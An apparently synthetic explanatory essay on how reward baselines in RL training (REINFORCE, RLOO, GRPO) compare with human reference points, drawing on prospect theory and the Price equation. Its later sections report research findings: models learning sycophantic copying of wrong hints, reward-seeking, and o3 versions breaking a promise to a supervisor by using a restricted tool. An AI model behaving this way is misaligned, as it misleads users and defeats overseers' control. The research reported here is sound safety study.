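# How relative-advantage baselines shape what learning agents come to value

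## Reference points in machine training and in human judgement

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a numerical score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. AI companies use it in the later stages of building a language model. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and a training program adjusts the model's weights after each batch. In most current methods, the program first subtracts a reference point from each score, such as the average score of several answers to the same question, and the difference determines whether the answer becomes more or less likely. An answer that scores 0.6 becomes more likely when the average is 0.4 and less likely when it is 0.8.

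People do something that looks similar. Psychologists and economists have found that we tend to judge an income, a weight in the hand or a gamble against what we are used to or what we expected, and that this can make us restless, reckless or inconsistent. To work out whether an agent that improves by beating a moving reference point picks up the same habits, we need to identify exactly where the reference point is in the machine and in the person.

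### From reward to update

An agent's policy, π, gives the probability that it picks each possible response in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the response is a whole answer, produced one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The reward, r, is the number a grader gives to one response. The grader may be another model that imitates human preferences, or a short program that checks a mathematical answer and returns 1 or 0.

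The basic recipe for turning rewards into changes of policy is REINFORCE, a family of algorithms that Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, defined for neural networks whose outputs are partly random. After each trial, every weight w in the network changes by

Δw = α (r − b) e

Here α is the learning rate, a small positive number, and b is the baseline, or reference point. The term e, which Williams named the characteristic eligibility, is the derivative of the log probability of the chosen response with respect to that weight. It measures how a slight increase in the weight would change the chance of giving the same response again. Moving the weights along e makes the response more likely, and moving them against e makes it less likely. The sign of r − b, called the advantage, therefore determines the direction of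 the change, and its size determines how far the change goes. The name REINFORCE is an acronym for the formula, with "Offset Reinforcement" standing for r − b.

A network with a single yes-or-no unit can show how the baseline affects learning. Suppose the unit outputs "yes" with probability 0.5, its only input is 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. For the kind of unit Williams used, the eligibility after a "yes" is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Suppose the unit outputs "yes" and the reward is 0.8. With a baseline of 0.6, the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01, and "yes" becomes slightly more likely. With a baseline of 0.9, the weight falls by 0.005, and "yes" becomes slightly less likely even though the reward is the same.

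That looks alarming if one takes a single update as a statement of what the agent is after. The average over many updates is a different matter. In modern notation, with x for the prompt, y for the response and J for the expected reward, the average update follows

∇J = E[(r − b) ∇ log π(y | x)]

and Williams proved that for any algorithm of this form the average change points in a direction in which expected reward rises. When all weights share one learning rate, the average change is exactly α times the gradient of expected reward, whatever the baseline. The proof needs the baseline to be independent of the response it judges, given the situation; a baseline like that pushes on all responses in a way that cancels on average. It also needs a world that holds still: Williams assumed that the inputs and the rewards come from fixed distributions.

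The usual reason for using a baseline is that a well-chosen one reduces noise in the updates. A training program sees only a handful of responses at a time, so its updates vary widely around their average. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, that this variation is worse when rewards are sparse, with most samples at 0 or 1. Williams acknowledged that the 1992 theorem gave no basis for preferring one baseline to another, and reported only a general belief that comparing rewards with past rewards improved learning.

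### Where the baseline comes from

The oldest of the common baselines is a running average of past rewards. Williams credits the idea to Sutton (1984), in *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, under the name "reinforcement comparison". A typical version updates the average a little after each reward:

new baseline = γ × latest reward + (1 − γ) × old baseline

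with γ between 0 and 1. If the baseline stands at 0.5, γ is 0.1 and the next reward is 1, the baseline moves to 0.55. A small γ gives a long memory and a large one a short memory. For Williams's theorem to apply, the program must compute the baseline before it counts the current reward. An agent whose rewards improve therefore drags its own reference point up behind it.

Some versions weight all past rewards equally. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, used as one of their baselines the plain average of all rewards so far in training. It costs almost nothing to compute, but it is a single number for every prompt. Say it stands at 0.5, and the model gives a right answer, worth 1, to a question it nearly always gets right and another to a question it nearly always gets wrong. Both answers receive an advantage of 0.5, although the second is much more of an achievement.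 (Williams had already pointed out that the average could instead depend on the input.)

A learned value function deals with this by predicting the reward from the situation. The best-known method that works this way is Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) describes training a function V(s) to estimate how much reward will follow from state s, then using its estimates to compute advantages. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the answer so far, so V gives a new baseline at every token. In the simplest case, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the value predicted just before that token. If a proof starts well and then goes wrong, PPO can in principle reinforce the good opening and penalize only the wrong step.

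Using a value model as the baseline requires a second large network. According to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the value model is typically about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train, because a grader usually scores only the finished answer, while the value model has to be accurate at every token.

Averaging over a group avoids the second network. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the rewards of those answers provide the baseline. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, proposed the version that leaves out the answer under judgement, now known as REINFORCE Leave-One-Out or RLOO. With K answers, the advantage of answer i is

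RLOO: Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other K − 1 rewards) / (K − 1)

Williams's condition holds because an answer's own reward never enters its baseline. Ahmadian and colleagues applied RLOO to training language models on human preferences, using Llama and Pythia models and two standard datasets, one of dialogues and one of summaries. They treated the whole answer as one action, because no real reward arrives before the end, and found that RLOO beat PPO on every pairing of model and dataset they tried. They also judged the RLOO baseline much more effective than the running average, since the program recalculates it for each prompt and each stage of the policy, though this requires extra sampling.

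*DeepSeekMath* introduced the variant that has since become standard for mathematics and code, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. It subtracts the mean of the whole group, the judged answer included, and then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

GRPO: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

DeepSeek's researchers sampled 64 answers to each question. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) still gives the GRPO formula with the division, for answers that a checker marks 1 or 0. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that RLOO saves the memory a separate value network would need, and that GRPO has succeeded in reasoning applications.

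Both PPO and GRPO also limit how far one round of updates can move the probability of a token, and many training runs add a penalty for drifting away from a frozen earlier copy of the model. Researchers call that copy the "reference model", but it is separate from the baseline, which is the level of reward to beat.

### One group of four

Suppose a model answers a question four times and one answer is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. Subtracting the mean from each reward gives the centred advantages. GRPO then divides these by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is the square root of 0.1875, or about 0.433. RLOO instead uses the mean reward of the other three answers as the baseline, which is 0 for the right answer and one third for each wrong answer.

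| | Right answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 |
| Centred advantage (reward minus group mean) | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| RLOO advantage | 1 | −0.33 |
| GRPO advantage | 1.73 | −0.58 |

Within this group, the three rows of advantages differ only in scale. In each row, the right answer's advantage is three times the size of a wrong answer's and has the opposite sign, and the row sums to zero (apart from rounding). The RLOO advantage is the centred advantage times K/(K − 1), which is 4/3 here. Lambert shows algebraically that this relation holds for any group, so GRPO without the division by the standard deviation is RLOO with a slightly different learning rate.

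Dividing by the standard deviation has a different effect, because the standard deviation changes from group to group. When two of four answers are right, it is 0.5 and the GRPO advantages are 1 and −1, so a right answer gets a smaller advantage than the 1.73 it gets when it is the only right one. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) classes PPO (in a suitable form) and RLOO as unbiased estimates of the gradient of expected reward, plain centring as proportional to an unbiased estimate, and GRPO with its division as biased. The figures 1.73 and −0.58 for one right answer in four come from dividing the squared deviations by four when computing the standard deviation. Statisticians estimating a spread from a sample often divide by K − 1 instead, which gives 1.5 and −0.5, and the formula in *DeepSeekMath* doesn't specify which to use.

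A wrong answer gets a negative advantage even though its reward was zero rather than negative. The right answer's positive advantage depends as much on the other answers' failures as on its own quality. If all four answers had been right, every advantage would have been zero. This dependence on the other answers is the reason for the comparison with people.

### Adaptation, gains and losses in people

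The psychologist Harry Helson developed the idea of an adaptation level from the 1940s on, at first to explain sensory judgements. People call a medium weight light after lifting heavy ones, and heavy after lifting light ones. Helson proposed that people judge a stimulus against a neutral point, which is a weighted average (on a logarithmic scale) of the stimuli under judgement, the background, and the lasting effects of past experience. A change in any of these shifts the neutral point, so people judge the same weight differently.

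Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell applied the idea to happiness in a 1971 essay, *Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society*. If people judge their fortunes against an adaptation level, better fortunes raise that level, the pleasure fades, and only a further improvement brings it back. They called this the hedonic treadmill. In 1978 Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 lottery winners with 22 people who had not won and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on a scale from 0 to 5, against 3.82 for the comparison group, a difference too small to mean much. They also took less pleasure than the others in everyday things such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend. The accident victims rated their happiness at 2.96, well below both other groups. This suggests that adaptation is incomplete, but the evidence is weak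 because the samples were small and nobody had measured these people's happiness beforehand.

In economics, the central work on how reference points affect choices is Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979). In one problem, respondents imagined receiving 1,000 on top of what they owned, then chose between a sure further 500 and an even chance of a further 1,000 or nothing. 84 percent took the sure 500. Other respondents imagined receiving 2,000, then chose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing, and 69 percent gambled. Both problems offer the same final outcomes, either a sure 1,500 on top of what respondents already owned or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, and differ only in the reference point.

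Kahneman and Tversky named this reversal the reflection effect and explained it with a value function over gains and losses. In the form they gave it in 1992, an outcome x, measured from the reference point, has the value

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses

with typical estimates of 0.88 for both α and β and 2.25 for λ. (This α is a curvature and has no connection with the learning rate.) Exponents below 1 mean that each further unit matters less than the one before, on either side. A sure gain of 500 is worth about 237 on this scale, and an even chance of 1,000 only about 218, so the sure thing wins. For losses the numbers are about −534 for the sure loss and −491 for the gamble, so the gamble wins. The factor λ is loss aversion: losses weigh roughly twice as much as equal gains. The theory also lets people overweight small probabilities, which can turn the pattern round,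 and that is why the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

The risk-seeking comes from the curve of the value function below the reference point, not from subtracting the reference point alone, and this distinction matters a good deal for machines. If α, β and λ were all 1, the value of an outcome would be the outcome minus a constant, and the two options in each of the problems above would tie.

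Prospect theory left open what the reference point is. Kahneman and Tversky mostly took it to be the status quo, while allowing that an expectation or an aspiration could take its place. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2006), made it the person's own recent expectations. In its simplest form their utility for an outcome c with a reference point ref is

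u(c | ref) = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(ref))

The first term, m(c), is ordinary satisfaction, which does not depend on a reference point. The second adds a feeling of gain or loss relative to what the person expected, with μ steeper for losses. If the person expected a range of outcomes, the model compares the actual outcome with each expected one and weights each comparison by the probability of the expected outcome. The running example is a shopper looking at shoes. A shopper who expected to buy a pair experiences going home without them as a loss, and will pay more to avoid it than someone who had no such plan. The expectations must also be realistic, so a plan counts as stable only if the person would still want to carry it out after coming to expect it.

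Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, in which the reference point is what a person expects, is the human theory closest to the baselines of machine training, since a value function or a group mean also estimates the reward the current policy can expect. Their theory also includes a term, m(c), for the utility of the outcome itself, so a person who gets exactly what they expected feels neither gain nor loss but still prefers more to less.

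### Three predictions

If trained agents resembled people in these respects, adaptation might make them settle for what they are used to or leave them never satisfied, so a test has to allow for both. An agent might settle because the advantage is zero when results match the baseline, and nothing then pushes the policy onward. Human research gives this prediction only partial support. It fits Herbert Simon's work of the 1950s on the aspiration level, the result that a person treats as good enough, better than it fits Brickman and Campbell's treadmill, in which people keep striving after the pleasure fades. Simon's decision-maker searches until an option reaches the aspiration level and then stops. That level rises after easy success and falls after failure.

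Prospect theory suggests that agents should seek risk when they are below the reference point. A model that mostly fails at a task, or whose answers fall short of a high baseline, would then come to prefer long shots to safe, mediocre responses, as the respondents facing a loss preferred the gamble. Subtracting a baseline would not produce this preference by itself; training would also need something that has the same effect as the curve in prospect theory's value function.

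Relative baselines could also produce preferences that shift with context. People judge Helson's medium weight to be light in one series and heavy in another, and experiments on human learning find that people carry such relative judgements from one set of options to the next. In group-based training, an answer worth 0.6 has a positive centred advantage among answers worth 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and a negative one among answers worth 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. An agent that learned to treat these advantages as the value of the answer itself would rank the same answer differently depending on which alternatives it first appeared with.

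### Wanting a comparison and learning from one

In the human theories, the reference point is part of what the person wants. The lottery winner's pleasure and the shopper's sense of loss depend wholly or partly on a comparison with it. REINFORCE uses the reference point to calculate policy updates, but those updates increase plain expected reward on average. Similarly, a teacher may grade on a curve to decide whom to coach and still care only about how much the class knows.

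A designer can also build a human-like reference point into an agent. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, did so in simulations meant to explain why people habituate and compare at all. They distinguished an objective reward, which defines the task the designer wants done, from a subjective reward, which the agent learns from. The subjective reward was a weighted sum of the objective reward, the objective reward minus what the agent had learned to expect from that action, and a comparison with an aspiration level. They then searched for the weights that earned the agent the most objective reward over its lifetime.

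Agents with the relative terms were less happy, as Dubey and colleagues measured it, but they learned faster than agents with the objective reward alone and outperformed them in a wide range of environments. The comparison term encouraged exploration. The approach failed when the aspiration level rose too high. It also failed when many options were nearly alike, in which case the agents stayed dissatisfied without performing any better. These results are some evidence against the simplest version of the complacency worry, since a reference point inside the reward kept agents exploring. They come from small simulated worlds and a method called Q-learning, which are very different from language model training.

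Those same agents contain both kinds of reference point, one subtracted in the update and one in the reward. Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q, of how good each action is, and after each reward it moves Q by a fraction of the gap between the reward and Q. If an action always gives a reward of 10 and has no later consequences, Q stops changing when 10 − Q = 0, so it settles at 10, the true value. If the reward is instead the expectation term alone, 10 − Q, the update subtracts Q a second time. Learning then stops when 10 − Q − Q = 0, and Q settles at 5. Subtracting Q in the reward, unlike subtracting it in the update, changes what the agent is estimating.

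In that example the options keep their order because every action's value halves, but the order can also change. Suppose an agent values improvement over its previous result and starts from 0. One course of action gives rewards of 9, 9 and 9, for a total of 27, and another gives 1, 2 and 10, for a total of 13. The improvements are 9, 0 and 0 on the first course and 1, 1 and 8 on the second. These add up to 9 and 10, so the agent prefers the course with the lower total reward. Training on total reward with a baseline of 20 instead gives advantages of 7 and −7, which move the agent towards the first course.

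### Three senses of "come to value"

"What an agent comes to value" can mean at least three things, and whether a baseline affects an agent's values depends on which meaning we use.

The trained objective is the quantity that the expected update increases, if there is such a quantity. It is a property of the training procedure, so it can be determined mathematically. For REINFORCE with a baseline that meets Williams's condition, the objective is expected reward, which does not depend on the reference point. GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, which complicates the answer.

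Another is the agent's disposition, meaning what the trained policy tends to do, including in situations that training never covered. The trained objective does not determine this. Training often stops well short of any maximum, and the noise and speed of the updates influence where the policy ends up. A policy can also behave in new situations in ways that its rewards never tested. In *DeepSeekMath*, for example, reinforcement learning on questions from two English-language sets of mathematics problems also improved the model on every other benchmark in the evaluation, including Chinese ones. If skill spreads like that, a preference for long shots might too. In the standard methods the model never receives the baseline as an input, and the baseline is gone once training ends, so any such preference would have to be a habit that the updates left in the weights, and finding out whether it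 exists takes experiments on trained models.

The last sense is a stored value, a lasting internal estimate of how good an option is, which the agent can apply to new choices. Examples are the Q of a Q-learning agent and the value function in PPO, although the latter usually belongs to a separate network that the developer can set aside after training. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* also allows the policy and the value function to share parameters, which makes the estimate harder to separate from the behaviour. A language model trained with RLOO or GRPO has no dedicated component for storing values. It might still form such estimates internally, but the algorithm does not require them.

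The comparison with people matters most for stored values. Suppose an agent learns about one pair of options that give rewards of 10 and 9, and separately about another pair that give 3 and 2, and stores each option's value relative to the average of its pair. It stores the options worth 10 and 3 as +0.5, and those worth 9 and 2 as −0.5. The agent chooses perfectly within each pair, but when offered the option worth 9 against the option worth 3, it takes the one worth 3.

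## What subtracting a baseline changes and what it leaves alone

A REINFORCE agent stores no values of that kind, so a baseline can affect it only by changing its policy updates. Under Williams's conditions, the baseline does not change the average update.

### Why the baseline drops out

The average update, E[(r − b) ∇ log π(y | x)], splits into a reward part and a baseline part:

E[r ∇ log π(y | x)] − E[b ∇ log π(y | x)]

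The reward part is the gradient of expected reward, so the proof has to show that the baseline part is zero. Take a single prompt, and suppose that b has the same value whichever response the model samples. Then b can come out of the average, which is a sum over all possible responses, each weighted by its probability:

E[b ∇ log π(y | x)] = b Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x)

The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so π ∇ log π is simply ∇π. A sum of derivatives is the derivative of the sum, which gives

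b Σ ∇π(y | x) = b ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all the responses add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. This means a model can't make all of its responses more likely at once.

If the yes-or-no unit outputs "yes" with probability 0.8, its eligibility is 0.2 after a "yes" and −0.8 after a "no". A "yes" is four times as likely as a "no", but its eligibility is a quarter the size, so the two cancel. The average eligibility is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and multiplying it by any baseline still gives 0.

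The baseline can also be random, as in RLOO, provided that it is independent of the response being scored, given the prompt. The average of the baseline times the eligibility is then the product of their averages, which is zero because the average eligibility is zero.

Baselines can also differ from prompt to prompt, and a larger advantage for right answers on one prompt need not mean a larger average update. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and a model gets an easy question right 90 percent of the time and a hard one 10 percent of the time. If each question's baseline is its own average reward, a right answer has an advantage of 0.1 on the easy question and 0.9 on the hard one, but right answers to the hard question are rare. If a separate yes-or-no unit decides between right and wrong on each question, the average update on the hard question is 0.1 × 0.9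 × 0.9 = 0.081 from right answers plus 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 from wrong ones, for a total of 0.09. On the easy question the two contributions are swapped, so the total is the same. Without any baseline, both averages would also be 0.09.

### Counting a response towards its own average

The group mean in GRPO includes the response under judgement, so it isn't independent of that response. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation for now, the advantage of response i is

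rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) / K

To get the average update, multiply this by the eligibility of response i and average each term separately. The leading rᵢ gives the full gradient of expected reward, ∇J. In the group mean, every reward other than rᵢ comes from a response that the model sampled independently, so its term averages to zero by the argument above. Only the response's own share of the mean is left, and that contributes ∇J / K. Therefore

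E[(rᵢ − group mean) ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)] = ∇J − ∇J / K = ((K − 1) / K) ∇J

The update points in the same direction but is a little shorter. With four responses, it is three quarters of its full length, and with the 64 that DeepSeek's researchers used, it is more than 98 percent. With a single response, the update is zero because that response's reward equals the average.

### Adding 100 to every reward

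If the grader adds 100 to every reward, the rewards in the group of four with one right answer go from 1, 0, 0 and 0 to 101, 100, 100 and 100. The mean also rises by 100, from 0.25 to 100.25, so the centred advantages stay at 0.75 and −0.25. A program with a group-relative baseline makes the same update as before.

Subtracting a baseline changes the individual updates but not their average. Suppose the yes-or-no unit outputs "yes" half the time, and "yes" is worth 1 and "no" is worth 0. Leaving the learning rate aside, the update without a baseline is 0.5 after a "yes" and 0 after a "no", which averages 0.25. If the grader adds 100 to both values, the updates become 50.5 and −50, which still average 0.25. It would then take about 40,000 trials for the noise in the measured average to shrink to 0.25. With a baseline of 100.5, every update is exactly 0.25, so one trial gives the average.

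Kahneman and Tversky's respondents changed their choices when part of the money moved from the outcomes to the starting point. Nothing like that happens to the trained objective here. The extra 100 raises the expected reward of every policy by the same amount, so a policy that was better than another is still better by the same margin. (This assumes one reward per response. An agent that collects a reward at every step, and can decide how long to go on, would learn to drag things out if each step paid 100 more.)

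### What the proof takes for granted

The proof of this result averages over responses from the current policy, but many training programs reuse a batch for several updates or generate answers with a copy of the model that lags behind. Unless the program reweights the old samples exactly, the eligibilities no longer average to zero, and the height of the baseline can affect the final policy. PPO and GRPO reweight the samples, but they also clip the weights, so the correction is inexact.

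Each reward must also depend only on its own response. If a grader ranks the answers against one another, a good answer lowers the others' rewards, and training can favour an answer for its effect on the group. Dividing by the group's standard deviation also breaks the proof, because the divisor depends on the response being judged. With right-or-wrong rewards, the division gives extra weight to prompts on which the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. Discarding groups because of their rewards can have the same effect, for instance by resampling a prompt until its answers don't all get the same score.

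Even when every condition holds, the result covers only the average of the next update from a given policy. A training run takes one sampled step, which changes the policy, and then draws its next samples from the changed policy. Two baselines that give the same average update can therefore lead to different policies. Suppose "yes" and "no" are both worth 1. The gradient of the trained objective is then zero, and so is the average update, whether the baseline is 1 or 0. With a baseline of 1, every advantage is zero and the unit stays at 50 percent. With a baseline of 0, each update makes the sampled answer more likely, so chance can move the unit a long way towards one answer, and two copies of it can end up favouring opposite answers.

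### What relative reward selects

If subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average update, training favours whatever correlates with reward, which can include features of a response that the grader never checks. Breeders have long known about this kind of side effect. From 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

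Evolutionary biologists keep account of such changes with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the same equation for language models. Let s(x, y) measure how much of some trait a response shows, for example 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level T is the average of s over prompts and responses. An update multiplies the probability of each response by a factor

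ω(x, y) = π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x)

so a response that becomes 20 percent more likely has an ω of 1.2. To find the new trait level, weight each response's score by its new probability, which is ω times the old one. The new level is therefore the average of ω × s under the old policy. With all averages taken over the old policy,

change in T = E[ω s] − E[s]

The new probabilities add up to 1, which means that ω averages 1. Multiplying E[s] by E[ω] therefore changes nothing, and the result is the definition of a covariance:

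change in T = E[ω s] − E[ω] E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

A trait becomes more common when the responses that show it gain probability relative to those that don't. The update may also change the score of a given response, for example when s measures something inside the network. The equation then has another term, E[ω Δs], where Δs is the change in the score.

In this example, the grader checks only whether an answer is right. Before the update, the model's right answers happen to sound confident more often than its wrong ones.

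| Kind of answer | Probability before | ω | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, confident | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.360 |
| Right, hesitant | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.120 |
| Wrong, confident | 0.20 | 0.867 | 0.173 |
| Wrong, hesitant | 0.40 | 0.867 | 0.347 |

The share of confident answers rises from 0.50 to about 0.533, although confidence itself brought no reward. For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the covariance also equals T(1 − T) times the gap between the average ω with the trait and the average ω without it. Here that is 0.25 × 0.133, which again gives 0.033. T(1 − T) is small when a trait is very rare, so a rare trait spreads slowly at first even if the gap is large, and a trait that no response has can't spread.

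Because ω averages 1 on each prompt, the covariance comes only from differences among answers to the same prompt. If a model uses bullet points in all its answers to easy questions and in none of its answers to hard ones, the high scores on the easy questions won't make bullet points more common, since there are no answers to the same questions without bullet points for comparison.

In the simplest case, ω is 1 + η(r − J), where η is a small step size and J is the average reward on that prompt. The change in the trait on that prompt is then η Cov(r, s). Adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't change the covariance, which is another form of the invariance result. In a real network, responses share weights, so an update that makes one response more likely also makes similar responses more likely. Researchers therefore have to measure ω by running the old and new versions of the model on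 the same responses.

Good answers also compete with one another for probability. According to a mathematical analysis in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a correct method of solving a problem loses probability if its incentive to grow is below the average of the methods in use, even though it earns full marks when the model uses it. On this analysis, a model tends to give up correct methods that are hard and specific to one field in favor of easier ones such as brute computation.

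### Arithmetic with a tempting hint

Soubki and colleagues first tried the idea on a policy small enough to compute exactly, a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each. Each of the 8,192 prompt-action pairs had a hidden quality that set its chance of earning a reward, and each either had or lacked a trait that the reward ignored. The researchers varied how common the trait was and how strongly it correlated with quality. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait spread when it was associated with high quality and declined when it was associated with low quality. The Price equation matched these changes throughout, but algebra guarantees that for a table like this one. The more informative result is that a trait with no effect on reward can become much more or less common during ordinary training.

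These updates included GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which breaks the invariance proof. The Price equation still applies, because it holds for any update that turns one set of probabilities into another, provided the new policy doesn't produce responses that were impossible under the old one.

The researchers then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions with four options, such as (36 + 22) × 6. Except in a control condition, each prompt also included someone's guess at the answer, which was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the condition. The reward was 1 for the right option and 0 otherwise, so agreeing with the guess earned nothing in itself. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses to each question.

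To measure sycophancy, they used 512 further questions and gave each one two different wrong hints. They measured how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the hint named that option than when it named the other. The difference is 0 if hints have no influence and 1 if the model always copies them. A model that is merely bad at arithmetic also scores 0, so this is a better test than counting how often the model agrees with the user.

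When hints were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, or when there were no hints, the influence of a wrong hint was near zero at the end of training. The agent ended up following almost every wrong hint in one of the three runs at 50 percent, and in two of the three runs at both 75 and 90 percent. In each condition, the change estimated from the Price equation was within 0.016 of the change measured directly, averaged over the three runs.

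Copying a hint that is right 25 percent of the time is no better than guessing among four options. Above that level, a model that can't yet do the arithmetic earns more by copying, so copying becomes more common. Oddly, some runs never stopped copying. The arithmetic was learnable, since the models trained without hints went on to answer 99 percent of the questions correctly, and a model that copies every hint in the 50 percent condition earns only about half the available reward. A likely reason is that when all eight responses copy the same hint, they get the same reward and every advantage is zero. A response that works out the sum could still earn more than the others, but the model hardly ever produces one.

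The experiment gives no evidence that the relative baseline made these models sycophantic. Copying correlated with plain reward early in training, so an update based on plain reward would also have favoured it on average. Soubki and colleagues didn't compare different baselines, and three runs per condition are too few for the exact proportions to mean much. But runs that differed only in their random seed diverged, which shows how much the outcome can depend on the path training takes.

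The same accounting worked for traits inside a network. In Qwen3.5-2B-Base, a somewhat larger model, the researchers tracked 15 "features", patterns of internal activity that a separate tool had identified. They trained the model on school mathematics problems for 20 updates and froze the layers that produce these features, so that only the choice of responses could change. Features initially associated with right answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. Most of this change happened within about five updates, while accuracy continued to improve. Across individual updates, the predicted and measured changes correlated at 0.98.

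As Soubki and colleagues acknowledge, this method describes changes after they happen and can't forecast a training run. Calculating ω requires the updated model, which doesn't exist until the change has been made.

### From accounts to forecasts

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, wants to know which pressures in training make a trait more common. Its paper *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework expresses these pressures as quantities that researchers can measure and compare. Earlier arguments about them were mostly verbal. The team tested the framework on several training pipelines and models. They hope that knowing which pressures favour misaligned traits will help developers design remedies that address the cause.

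*Value Dynamics*, a smaller project done in five weeks for a BlueDot course, did make forecasts, in a setting simpler than reinforcement learning. Its author first trained two models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to favour risky gambles or to describe themselves as writers of insecure code. In each round, a model wrote six answers to a prompt, a judge kept two, and the model trained on those. The spread of the value among the six answers, multiplied by the correlation between that value and the judge's preferences, accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in how far the kept answers differed from the whole set.

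This version of the covariance idea can be used to make forecasts, because both numbers are available before the judge chooses. Using only the first round's measurements, the forecast of a run's final value was off by 0.118 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.431 when assuming no change. Most of the remaining error arose because the judge's correlation with the value drifted as the answers changed. In one set of runs with the same starting point, this drift made the value rise in some runs and fall in others. The models were small and the loops short, and training on a few selected answers differs from updating on advantages.

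### Can training select for caring about reward?

If training spreads whatever goes along with high reward, it might spread an interest in reward itself. Alex Turner argued against assuming this in the 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. On Turner's account, training uses reward to strengthen the computations that came before the reward, and an agent can end up with many kinds of strengthened computations without ever having a concept of reward. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, repeats Turner's example of a robot that has learned to grab trash whenever its trash detector is active near the centre of its view. That rule could earn the robot a lot of reward without referring to reward.

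The Price equation is compatible with either outcome, because the trash rule and a habit of asking what the grader will reward would each spread if they correlated with reward. Which one wins depends on what the model already does some of the time and on how much reward each earns in training.

The blog post *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to work out when responses that reason about reward might win out over responses that rely on task-specific habits. On a single task, reasoning about reward takes over if it starts out more successful and the habit doesn't improve too quickly, or if it improves much faster than the habit. Adding more tasks helps it further when it transfers between them at least as well as the habits do. The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task by habit does nothing for a response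 that reasons about reward.

This is hard to test on a real model, because a model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do what its developers intend behave alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. Cheating isn't a reliable sign of wanting to please the grader either. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could rig its software tests but writes honest code because it reasons that a grader would probably notice. That model is seeking reward without exploiting any flaw in it. Conversely, a well-known game-playing agent exploited a flaw in its reward by steering a boat in circles to collect points, without any idea of what a grader is.

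Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided the problem by changing what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader favoured one style of code and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, favoured the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style its supposed grader favours, the model is sensitive to what it believes earns reward. The conflict between authorities matters because a model trained only on documents about the grader's preference may infer that users share it.

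The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more often than early ones did, while choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. The researchers also tested a higher-stakes case, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool but could then finish its task only by using it.

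| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it had seen any of the documents, so the striking change is the drop once the model believed that honesty was advantageous. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, and the researchers suspect this was because the documents drew attention to honesty in general.

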